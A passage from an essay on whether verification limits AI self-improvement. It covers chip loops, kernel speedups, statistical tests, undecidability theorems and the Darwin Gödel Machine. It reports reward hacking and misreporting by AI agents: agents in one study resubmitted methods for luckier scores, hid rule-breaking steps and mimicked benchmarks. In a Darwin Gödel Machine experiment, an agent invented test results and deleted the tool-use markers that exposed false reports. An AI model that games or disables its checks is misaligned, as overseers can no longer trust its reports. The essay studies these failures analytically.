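Eth and Davidson use a toy model of research that can also describe checking. One AI writes one paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AIs. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each requires 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The dividing line is a factor of 2, where the work grows as fast as the workforce.

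Suppose the capacity for checking also doubles with each improvement, because AI does the checking or because the checks run on the improved computers. The time each check takes then depends on how quickly the amount of checking work grows. The table starts with a check that takes three months.

| Checking work after each doubling of capability | Time per check | Length of the check after five doublings |
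|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Halves each time | About 3 days |
| 1.5 times as much | Falls by a quarter | About 3 weeks |
| 2 times as much | Stays the same | 3 months |
| 3 times as much | Rises by half | About 23 months |
| 4 times as much | Doubles each time | 8 years |

Harris's account of steady design cycles at Intel fits the middle row. The chip industry's rule of thumb is that verification grows with the square of design complexity, which would imply the bottom row if doubling capability meant doubling complexity. When an AI changes only part of a system, it could avoid that outcome by reusing parts it has already checked, as chipmakers do. It probably couldn't do this when training a new model from scratch.

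Rising verification time can go unnoticed for a while. Suppose that in the loop that starts with 21 months of research and three months of checking, research time halves with each generation while checking time rises by half. The generations then take 24, 15, 12, 12.75 and about 16.5 months. The loop accelerates strongly at first, while checking is still a small part of the total. By the fifth generation, checking takes up more than 90% of the time and the loop is slowing down. Ord makes the more general point that growth over a limited period can't establish whether a loop will end in an explosion.

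### A chip loop in months

For chips, the steps are concrete enough to add up. The figures in the next table are round-number assumptions. The six months for manufacturing matches the estimate TechNode relayed, but the other figures could easily be too high or too low by half. The loop starts with a new design and ends when the developer has enough new chips to do its research on them. The table leaves out overlap, so "checks before tapeout" means only the time that checking adds after design work has finished.

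| Step | Human pace | Design 10 times faster | Checks faster too | No respin either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Checks before tapeout | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Manufacture of first chips | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tests on first chips | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One respin | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Volume production and installation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total months** | **33** | **27.6** | **20.2** | **14.2** |
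| Growth per year if each generation doubles performance | 29% | 35% | 51% | 80% |

Faster design alone saves only 5.4 of the 33 months. Faster checks save another 7.4 months. Avoiding the respin saves 6 more, which suggests that an AI's ability to get a chip right the first time could matter nearly as much as its ability to check quickly.

Once design is fast, the loop takes 27.6 months, and the two checking steps and the respin account for 15 of them. Without those three, the loop would take 12.6 months, so on these assumptions verification makes it a little over twice as long. Manufacturing takes up most of the 12.6 months and would keep the loop at about a year even if every design were perfect.

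The results depend heavily on the assumed respin. A second respin would add six months to any of the first three columns. But a respin that changed only the wiring might take much less than six months, and the company could use the faulty chips for some of its research in the meantime.

A developer could also run two projects half a loop apart. In the fastest column, it would then get a new chip about every seven months. But the AI designing each chip would run on hardware from projects that had already finished, so a gain in computing speed would still take the full 14.2 months to produce a better chip.

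## What has to be checked when AI changes its own software?

Changing software avoids the manufacturing time that kept the chip loop at about a year. A company can install a changed program in minutes and usually restore the old version if it fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI's growing role in the company's research and engineering, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Anthropic's model Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. By comparison, a complete respin of a chip takes about six months.

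However, restoring the old version helps only once someone has noticed the fault, and it doesn't recover the resources already used. If a bad mix of training data spoils a three-month training run, the developer still has the old model but has lost three months of computing, which is closer to a chip respin than to an ordinary software bug.

A single wrong sum proves that a chip is faulty, but AI software is also harder to judge because a language model can fail a question that its predecessor answered correctly and still be the better model. Developers therefore accept a new model when it does better than the old one on a sample of tasks by more than chance would explain.

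The difficulty of getting that evidence depends on the kind of change. The times below are rough estimates.

| Change | What the developer needs to know | Usual check | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster kernel | The output is the same and the speed is higher | Tests and timing | Minutes to hours |
| New training code or a new fine-tuning method | The trained model is better, and no worse elsewhere | Small training runs and benchmarks | Hours to days |
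| A new architecture or data mix | The gain survives at full size | A series of larger and larger runs | Weeks to months |
| A choice of research direction | The direction is worth pursuing | Expert opinion, then waiting for results | Months to years |

### Faster code

A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation, such as multiplying matrices, many times. A faster kernel should give the same results as the old one, apart from rounding, so the old kernel can serve as the specification. Speed is also easy to measure. If timings vary by 1% from run to run, about 16 timings of each version are enough to detect a 1% gain reliably, and a 20% gain is obvious almost immediately.

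Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that automates this kind of work. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate. Two Gemini language models propose changes, and the most promising programs become starting points for further changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to encryption software on Google's AI chips, explains that only correct programs with high scores are reused in this way.

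AlphaEvolve made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up could save no more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing part of a language model, by up to 32.5%. A scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. Optimizing kernels used to take experts weeks, but with AlphaEvolve it took days of automated experiments.

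This is a self-improvement loop, since Gemini helped speed up the training of Gemini. But doubling the training speed would take about 70 savings of 1%, and each kernel can provide only a limited number of them.

AlphaEvolve also rewrote the RTL of an arithmetic circuit in Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) to remove unnecessary bits. Google DeepMind stresses that the new circuit had to pass verification that it still worked correctly, and VentureBeat reports that the TPU's designers checked it. Equivalence checking suits this kind of change because the old circuit defines the right output. Google then included the circuit in an upcoming TPU, so the change could bring no benefit until that chip was built, whereas a faster kernel can be used as soon as it passes its tests.

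Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar task. The model gets code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it doesn't translate into a real training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative because they all had the same checks and starting code. Better models found much larger improvements, so the checks weren't what limited the earlier ones.

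Building a checker can take much longer than using it. Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on more than 50 mathematical problems within hours, because such problems usually come with an exact definition of a better answer. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that guided the system towards valid solutions. Engineers who speed up an existing kernel avoid most of this work.

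### Small training runs

A new fine-tuning method is meant to change what the model does, so the developer can't check the method just by comparing the new model's output with the old model's. Someone has to train a model with the method and measure the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that AI agents can do this quickly when the models are small and the goal is measurable.

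The study covered ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score.

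The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on just one benchmark. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 64% of one gap and none of the other would score 0, while one that closed 25% of both would score 25%. An ordinary average would have ranked the first method higher. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise.

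For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human one, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

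Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The result may therefore reflect fast checking as much as the quality of the agents' ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, which at half an hour of training each is only about 75 processor-hours.

Testing many methods also makes luck more important, since the best score out of 150 probably belongs to a method that was both good and lucky. Suppose a developer tests 150 changes that do nothing, each on its own set of 1,000 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50%. The best will score about 54%. The developer can correct for luck by testing the winner again on fresh questions, but this adds another check. Some of the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others hid steps that broke the rules or wrote training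 data that imitated the benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

### How many questions does a small gain need?

Suppose the old version of a model answers 50% of questions correctly and the new one 51%. A developer who gives each version its own random sample of questions needs enough of them to tell this gain from chance. By the usual convention, the test should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of questions for each version is then

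n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51, this gives 7.85 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 questions per version. The gain is squared in the denominator, so detecting half the gain takes four times as many questions.

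Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which version is better, so only the disagreements matter. Suppose that out of 10,000 questions, the new version gets 550 right that the old one got wrong, and 450 wrong that the old one got right. The new version's lead of 100 is about three times its standard error of roughly 32. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 10,000 questions, the same gain of one percentage point would be only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

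| Comparison | Questions for a one-point gain | Questions for a half-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each version | 39,000 each | 157,000 each |
| Same questions, versions disagree on 10% | 7,800 | 31,000 |
| Same questions, versions disagree on 2% | 1,600 | 6,300 |

Pairing helps most when the two versions are very similar, such as when a developer has changed only the instructions given to a model. Two models trained from scratch are likely to disagree on more questions, so pairing helps less.

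Adding more test questions also can't remove the randomness of training. Two runs of the same recipe with different random starting points produce slightly different models. If their scores typically vary by half a point, a developer needs about four training runs of each recipe to detect a one-point gain, and about sixteen to detect a half-point gain. That many runs is practical when each takes half an hour, but not when each takes three months. Developers can instead measure how well a model predicts text, which gives a smoother score than counting right answers, but better prediction does not guarantee a more useful model.

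Testing on a large sample is expensive but can be done quickly, because different computers can handle different questions at the same time. If each question were a software task that took an agent an hour, testing two versions on 39,000 tasks each would take 78,000 hours of agent time. A thousand agents working in parallel would finish in just over three days. Finding that many good tasks is harder than running them.

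In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested MetaRSI-v1, a system that improves a model by changing its training data, its weights or its scaffold (the instructions and tools around it). They used four benchmarks, which had between 60 and 731 questions or tasks. If a model starts at 50% accuracy and the versions before and after a change are tested on separate questions, 731 tasks are enough to reliably detect a gain of about 7 points, and 60 questions a gain of about 24. On the 60-question benchmark, taken from a mathematics competition, MetaRSI-v1 scored four points higher than a version that made the same kinds of change in a fixed order, a difference of between two and three questions. Tan and colleagues averaged each score over five runs, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but doesn't add questions.

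Gains also tend to shrink as a loop continues, and smaller gains take more tasks to confirm. Tan and colleagues had six leading models improve their own scaffolds over three rounds, on a benchmark of 89 computer tasks. The average gain was 7.3 points in the first round, 2.8 in the second and 1.2, or about one task, in the third. For a single model with these average scores, confirming the first gain would take about 400 separate tasks per version, and confirming the third about 9,200.

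### Gains that have to survive scaling

A new architecture or data mix may help a small model but not a large one. For instance, it might help the small model learn something that the large one would have learned anyway. Developers therefore test promising ideas at several sizes before they risk a full training run.

Suppose a full training run would occupy all of a company's computers for three months. The company tests 300 ideas with a thousandth of that computing each, then the best 20 with a hundredth each, and then the best three with a tenth each. These rounds use 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 of a full run, so together they would take about 72 days on the same computers. The numbers are invented, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that most research and development computing goes to producing data and to internal research rather than to final training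 runs, though only part of that is checking.

Anthropic describes a promising result that did not scale well. It gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", which Anthropic learned only by running further tests.

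The methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents found carried over, but only to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate experiment, the agents searched for a week at a time directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together. Working directly on a large model avoids having to scale methods up, but each attempt takes more computing. Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates also depend on how large a useful experiment has to be.

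A fast internal score can also become misleading partway through a project. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human help. It placed 8th out of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. Along the way, candidates reached record highs on the system's own development score while their external score did not move. The system could detect this only because it had a second, independent score, and it then began to treat a very high development score as evidence against a candidate.

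### Research judgement and human review

Choosing what to work on is the hardest kind of decision to check, because it may not be clear whether the choice was right until the project has succeeded or failed. Anthropic tried to use hindsight to measure how well its models make such choices. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

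These percentages overstate the models' judgement relative to people's, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence, though it relies on an AI judge.

Wrong judgements can also go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even well-meaning AIs doing research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs detect. Developers would then be confident that a new system was safe when it wasn't. A benchmark won't reveal the error if the error was choosing the wrong benchmark.

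It is also unclear how AI would learn this kind of judgement. In mathematics, a company can have AI generate many problems and solutions, keep the ones that pass a check and train the next model on them. According to Transformer, Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to develop general learning methods this way and apply them to other fields. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that skills such as research taste take real experience to learn, and that much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Collecting it would delay the process by years.

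Even ordinary code still needs some human judgement. By the second quarter of 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and the typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review has become a bottleneck, which Anthropic explains with Amdahl's law. If reviewing code had taken 10% of an engineer's time, reviewing eight times as much at the same pace would take 80%.

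Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change. When the company ran this reviewer on past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful addition because the existing checks had missed these bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users, and false alarms would take up some of the time saved.

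Anthropic doesn't expect progress to stall, but says it could, for example if more computing and data don't produce good research judgement, or if chips and electricity run short. If AI learns to build its own successors, Anthropic expects the pace to depend entirely on computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods, while people concentrate on oversight and verification. That forecast assumes the AI would not have to wait for the people. A company that required human approval for each new model could still be limited by how fast its reviewers work.

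Anthropic has some interest in making its progress look fast. Fortune (2026) noted that the company published the account in June 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a recursive self-improvement "hype train". Anthropic's report of a bottleneck in its code review is more credible than its productivity figures, because the company gains little by admitting the problem.

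### Have loops closed only where checking is cheap?

The 1,250-paper survey ranks the signals that self-improving systems use, from strongest to weakest: proof checkers, tests that run the code, AI judges, and the model's own confidence. Chen, Wang and Qu put AlphaEvolve near the top and observe that systems improve themselves more when they have stronger signals. They describe this as "a qualitative pattern", not a measured law.

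Tan and colleagues go further and state this as a law: "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier." They placed 22 fields on a ladder according to how people check practical work in each, then counted the self-improvement loops that 45 published systems had closed. Some systems counted in more than one field.

| Rung | How people check the work | Fields | Loops closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic tests or exact answers | 9 | 41 |
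| 2 | Simulation | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Experiments with instruments | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Expert judgement | 6 | 1 |

Fields on higher rungs, where checking is harder, tend to have fewer loops (rank correlation −0.75). The only loop on rung 5 is in law, and it classified criminal charges, a task that a machine can grade.

The way Tan and colleagues chose the systems favours this result. A system had to report a number on a named benchmark to be included, so a loop that improved a legal assistant using only lawyers' opinions would be excluded. The candidates came from three surveys and three community lists, so unpublished work inside companies is missing. AlphaEvolve and A-Evolve-Training are also missing from the 45 systems, so the count is far from complete. Adding those two would strengthen the pattern, though, because both relied on automatic scores.

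Nobody has counted the failed attempts to build loops. A lack of loops in a field such as history would be good evidence that checking is a barrier if fifty teams had tried and failed, but little evidence if nobody had tried. Chen, Wang and Qu suggest that easy checks also attract researchers, because experiments are faster to run and easier to publish. Loops would then be common in programming and mathematics even if they were just as feasible elsewhere.

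Tan and colleagues also added four fields to the ladder because newly included systems had closed loops there, and all four were on rungs 1 and 2. This alone could have created some of the correlation. But without those fields, the correlation for the other 18 is −0.79, so they don't explain the result.

Most of the pattern comes from the difference between rung 1 and the higher rungs. Among the 12 original fields above rung 1, the correlation is only about −0.36, which could easily be chance with so few fields. The data therefore show that published loops are concentrated in programming, mathematics and exam-style questions, but they are much weaker evidence on whether, for example, a field that relies on laboratory experiments is easier to enter than one that relies on expert opinion.

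The evidence that capability matters less than checking is even weaker. When Tan and colleagues controlled for the rung, the correlation between a field's loops and the models' ability in it fell from 0.64 to 0.45, which was not statistically significant. But with only 17 fields, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so capability could still matter a great deal. The two causes are also hard to separate, because companies can train models more easily on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Easy checking may be part of the reason that models are good at programming.

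Tan and colleagues classify 31 of the 45 systems (69%) as having a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. They classify another ten, which used scores from games or simulators, as having open targets. Those scores are also automatic, so at least 41 of the 45 systems (91%) had checks that took little effort, more than the published count suggests.

An experiment avoids many of these selection effects because the researchers decide which loops get a check. In Mirror Loop, an experiment described by Chen, Wang and Qu, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without outside feedback, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round increased the amount of new information again. This is better evidence that checking itself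 makes a difference, although the experiment covered only four kinds of task and measured change in the text rather than long-term improvement.

Checks that are accurate and easy to run are still not enough to keep a loop going. The survey also describes a study of models trained to write code, in which automatic tests correctly showed whether each program worked. The models' success rate rose and then collapsed during the same training run, sometimes to almost zero.

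## Do undecidability results rule out verified self-improvement?

The theory of computation sets a further limit on checking, which more time, more money or better tests would not remove. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behaviour. A behaviour is something a program does, such as returning 1 for a certain input, and not a feature of its text, such as its length. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Performs better than the current version" is usually a behaviour of this kind, so no checker can judge every possible new version correctly.

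The theorem does not rule out a checker that can judge one particular program, or a large and useful class of them. For example, Klein and colleagues proved what the seL4 kernel does. Whether the theorem slows self-improvement therefore depends on which changes a system tries to make and whether it has to judge all of them.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is the strictest design for verified self-improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it as a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function, which defines success and can penalize computing time.

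The search continues until it finds new code and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. Carrying on includes continuing to search, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial search method.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. He concedes that, on an extreme reading of Rice's theorem, it could prove only trivial improvements. He replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. The machine also doesn't have to calculate the exact value of a change. It might easily prove, for example, that doubling the speed of part of its proof search is worth the time it takes to install the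 new code.

A similar reply applies to any real computer, because its memory is finite. In principle, a larger computer could settle every question about its behaviour by following it through all its states. But even a small circuit can have far too many states to follow, so the check can be impractical even though it is decidable.

The Gödel machine's initial search for proofs can also be very slow. It tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks quickly with the program's length. Suppose the right program has ten instructions, each chosen from 100 possibilities. Its share is 1 in 10^20. Even if it needed only ten steps to write its proof, the search would take about 10^21 steps, or some 30,000 years at a billion steps a second. The machine could switch to a faster search, but it would first have to find a proof that the switch was worthwhile.

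### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI acts only after proving from a fixed set of axioms that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't predict which proofs the successor will find, so it tries to establish in advance that whatever these axioms prove is true.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. It therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. For example, suppose the axioms proved "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1". Since they also prove that 0 = 1 is false, they would prove that 0 = 1 has no proof. That would prove their own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible for any such consistent system.

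LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle. The AI could instead build a successor with weaker axioms, whose reliability it can prove, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces work on the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are more intelligent than it is. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the theory of self-improving AI.)

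The obstacle matters most to a system that relies on one proof, made in advance, covering everything its successors will do. A developer can instead check each generation's changes separately, using a small proof checker that people trust. These checks add to the time each generation takes, but Löb's theorem does not determine by how much.

### A change built to defeat its checker

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) applies these ideas to a system that proposes changes to itself and has an automatic checker accept or reject them. The checker must always finish. The question is whether it can also be sound (it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement) and complete (it never rejects one that is).

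Their proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current program outputs 0, so it scores 0. Now consider a new program that does the following:

1. It runs the checker on itself, as a proposed replacement for the current program.
2. If the checker accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the checker rejects, it outputs 1.

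If the checker accepts this program, the program scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the checker isn't sound. If the checker rejects it, the program scores 1 and is an improvement, so the checker isn't complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The same argument works for any measure that depends only on what programs do, as long as some program scores higher than another.

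Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add that finding an improvement is no easier than judging one. Any procedure meant to return an improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one will fail on some list, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The theorems also rule out a checker that makes random choices and is wrong at most a third of the time, because a computer could turn it into an always-correct checker by working through all its possible choices and taking the majority verdict. Keeping the checker secret makes it harder to construct a case the checker gets wrong, but such a case still exists. The theorems do not cover a checker that consults a person.

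A checker can easily be sound alone, by rejecting every change, or complete alone, by accepting every change. The Gödel machine takes a more useful approach and accepts only changes that come with a valid proof of improvement. Such a checker is sound but misses infinitely many real improvements.

#### Bounded tests

Both guarantees are possible again if the developer limits the tests and the number of proposals. Suppose the checker considers at most 1,000 proposals, limits the time for generating each one, and runs each for at most a million steps. It returns the first proposal that scores higher within that limit than the current program. This procedure always finishes, returns only programs with higher test scores, and finds one if it is among the proposals. It takes at most roughly a billion steps, plus the time for generating the proposals.

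The self-defeating program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole checking procedure inside itself. That takes longer than its own time limit, so it scores 0.

However, the guarantees cover only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the test score but reduce the number of tasks the program can solve. In an example with ten tasks, the first version solves all ten but takes too long on each, so its test score is 0. Each change lets the program solve one task quickly but makes it fail another. After five changes, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its test score is 5.

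A test with a longer time limit would expose the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. If an ordinary test took one day and the longer one took 30, adding the longer test after every tenth generation would raise the average testing time per generation from one day to four. If the longer test found a loss, the developer might also have to discard up to ten generations of work. How often such tests are needed is an open question when the system can adapt to their schedule.

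### Changing the agent and changing the checker

A better agent with the same checker finds acceptable solutions faster but does not expand the range of tasks for which the checker could accept a solution. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of progress and demonstrates both with a small program-repair task.

Each program is a tree of seven logic gates with eight inputs, and each gate can be AND, OR or exclusive-or. A repair procedure has to find gates that make the program match a hidden target. After each wrong attempt, the checker gives it an input on which the attempt failed. One version of the procedure ignores these inputs and tries the programs in a fixed order. The other skips any program that would fail on an input it has already received.

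| Gates the procedure may change | Targets it can reach | Average checks without feedback | Average checks with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four nearest the inputs | 81 | 41 | 5.6 |
| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.4 |

Using the feedback cuts the number of checks by a factor of about 100 in the larger case, but both versions reach the same targets. To reach more, the procedure must be allowed to change more gates. If the final gate has to stay an AND, for example, no search method can produce certain programs that end in an OR.

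Reducing the number of checks doesn't reduce computing by the same factor, because the procedure itself has to test the skipped programs against the known failures. Fewer checks would still be well worth the extra computing if each check were a slow physical experiment. Lu's procedures are simple searches with no language model, so the factor of 100 is not a forecast for AI research.

Replacing the checker is riskier than replacing the agent, because someone has to establish again that the new checker accepts only correct solutions. A self-improvement loop with a fixed checker avoids this work, but it can make only the kinds of progress that the checker can detect.

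#### Accepting some errors

A developer may tolerate a small risk of accepting a bad change. Lu gives a cautious rule for comparing two versions on fresh questions while limiting the total risk over many decisions. For a single decision with a 5% risk of error, an observed gain of one percentage point needs about 60,000 questions. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 1,000 decisions takes about 198,000 questions per decision, or 3.3 times as many. Over a million decisions, each takes about 5.6 times as many as a single decision would. A long series of improvements therefore needs stricter checks than a single one, but the number of questions per check grows slowly as the series gets longer.

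This calculation assumes that the developer uses fresh questions for each decision. Suppose a secret test consists of one task chosen from 100, and each of 100 candidates can solve a different one. Each candidate has a 1% chance of passing, but a developer who tries them all on the same task is certain to find one that passes. The rule must also allow for differences between the test and real use. If the test consistently favours the wrong version, more questions only make the developer more confident in the mistake.

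### From theorems to speed

The impossibility results apply to a checker that has to handle every possible program, but a developer only needs the checker to verify enough good changes to keep improving the system. If a hundred proposals would help and the checker can prove this for ten, the developer can adopt those ten. Losing the other ninety may slow progress, but the theorems give no estimate of how many useful changes a developer would miss in practice.

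Undecidability is also a poor guide to how long a check takes. It is decidable whether two circuits always give the same outputs, but checking can be quick or impractically slow, depending on the circuits. No program can decide for every program whether it ever stops, but a programmer can see at once that many ordinary programs do. Moser and colleagues present their impossibility theorems as worst-case results that do not prevent self-improvement, and Lu writes that his structural results do not bound how fast self-improvement can proceed in practice.

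### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the Gödel machine's self-rewriting but replaced its proofs with benchmark tests. They considered it impossible in practice to prove the benefit of most changes to an AI system. For instance, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

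The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024) and simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, another model reads records of the agent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the agent then makes by editing its own code. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, but favour those with high scores and few descendants.

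After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a step that chose the best of several attempts at a task. Much of the gain on SWE-bench carried over when the model or benchmark changed. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%. The improvements found on Polyglot transferred less well, adding only a little over one point with either of two other models.

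Only 51.3% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest. It kept agents that scored worse than their parents, and two of these were ancestors of the best final agent. Soundness requires rejecting every change that makes things worse, so it would have excluded both. When Zhang and colleagues always started from the highest-scoring agent instead, the result was only 39.7%. The system could tolerate bad changes because it could return to earlier versions. When it kept only the latest working agent and could not go back, it reached 23%.

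The tests were also noisy. To save money, the system tested each agent on 10 tasks, then tested the more promising ones on additional tasks. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of that difference probably came from selecting an agent that got lucky on those 50 tasks.

A more serious fault appeared in a separate experiment on false reports of tool use. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests, and invented the results, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop this, and measured success using markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a tool. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, which left the detector unable to find false reports without fixing the problem.

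The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agent, and found that such cheating was more common when they left it visible. The cheating resembles the theorem's program that exploits its checker, but the cause was much more ordinary, since the agent could edit the code that produced the evidence. Recording tool use where the agent couldn't alter it would have closed this loophole without solving any undecidable problem.

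Later systems keep the tests but try to improve them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators change along with the agents. That design adds Lu's task of checking the new checker.

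One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It worked on two agents at a time, and writing and testing the changes for each pair took roughly eight hours. The time and expense came from running language models on coding tasks, and undecidability added nothing to either. A theorem would show that verification must be slow only if it set a minimum time for checking the kinds of changes developers actually make, and none of these theorems does.

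## How much chip verification has AI automated?

By late 2026, AI could do many of the separate tasks in chip verification and could sometimes verify a small design from start to finish. It did not do the whole job reliably, and there is no good public evidence that it can verify a commercial chip without engineers.

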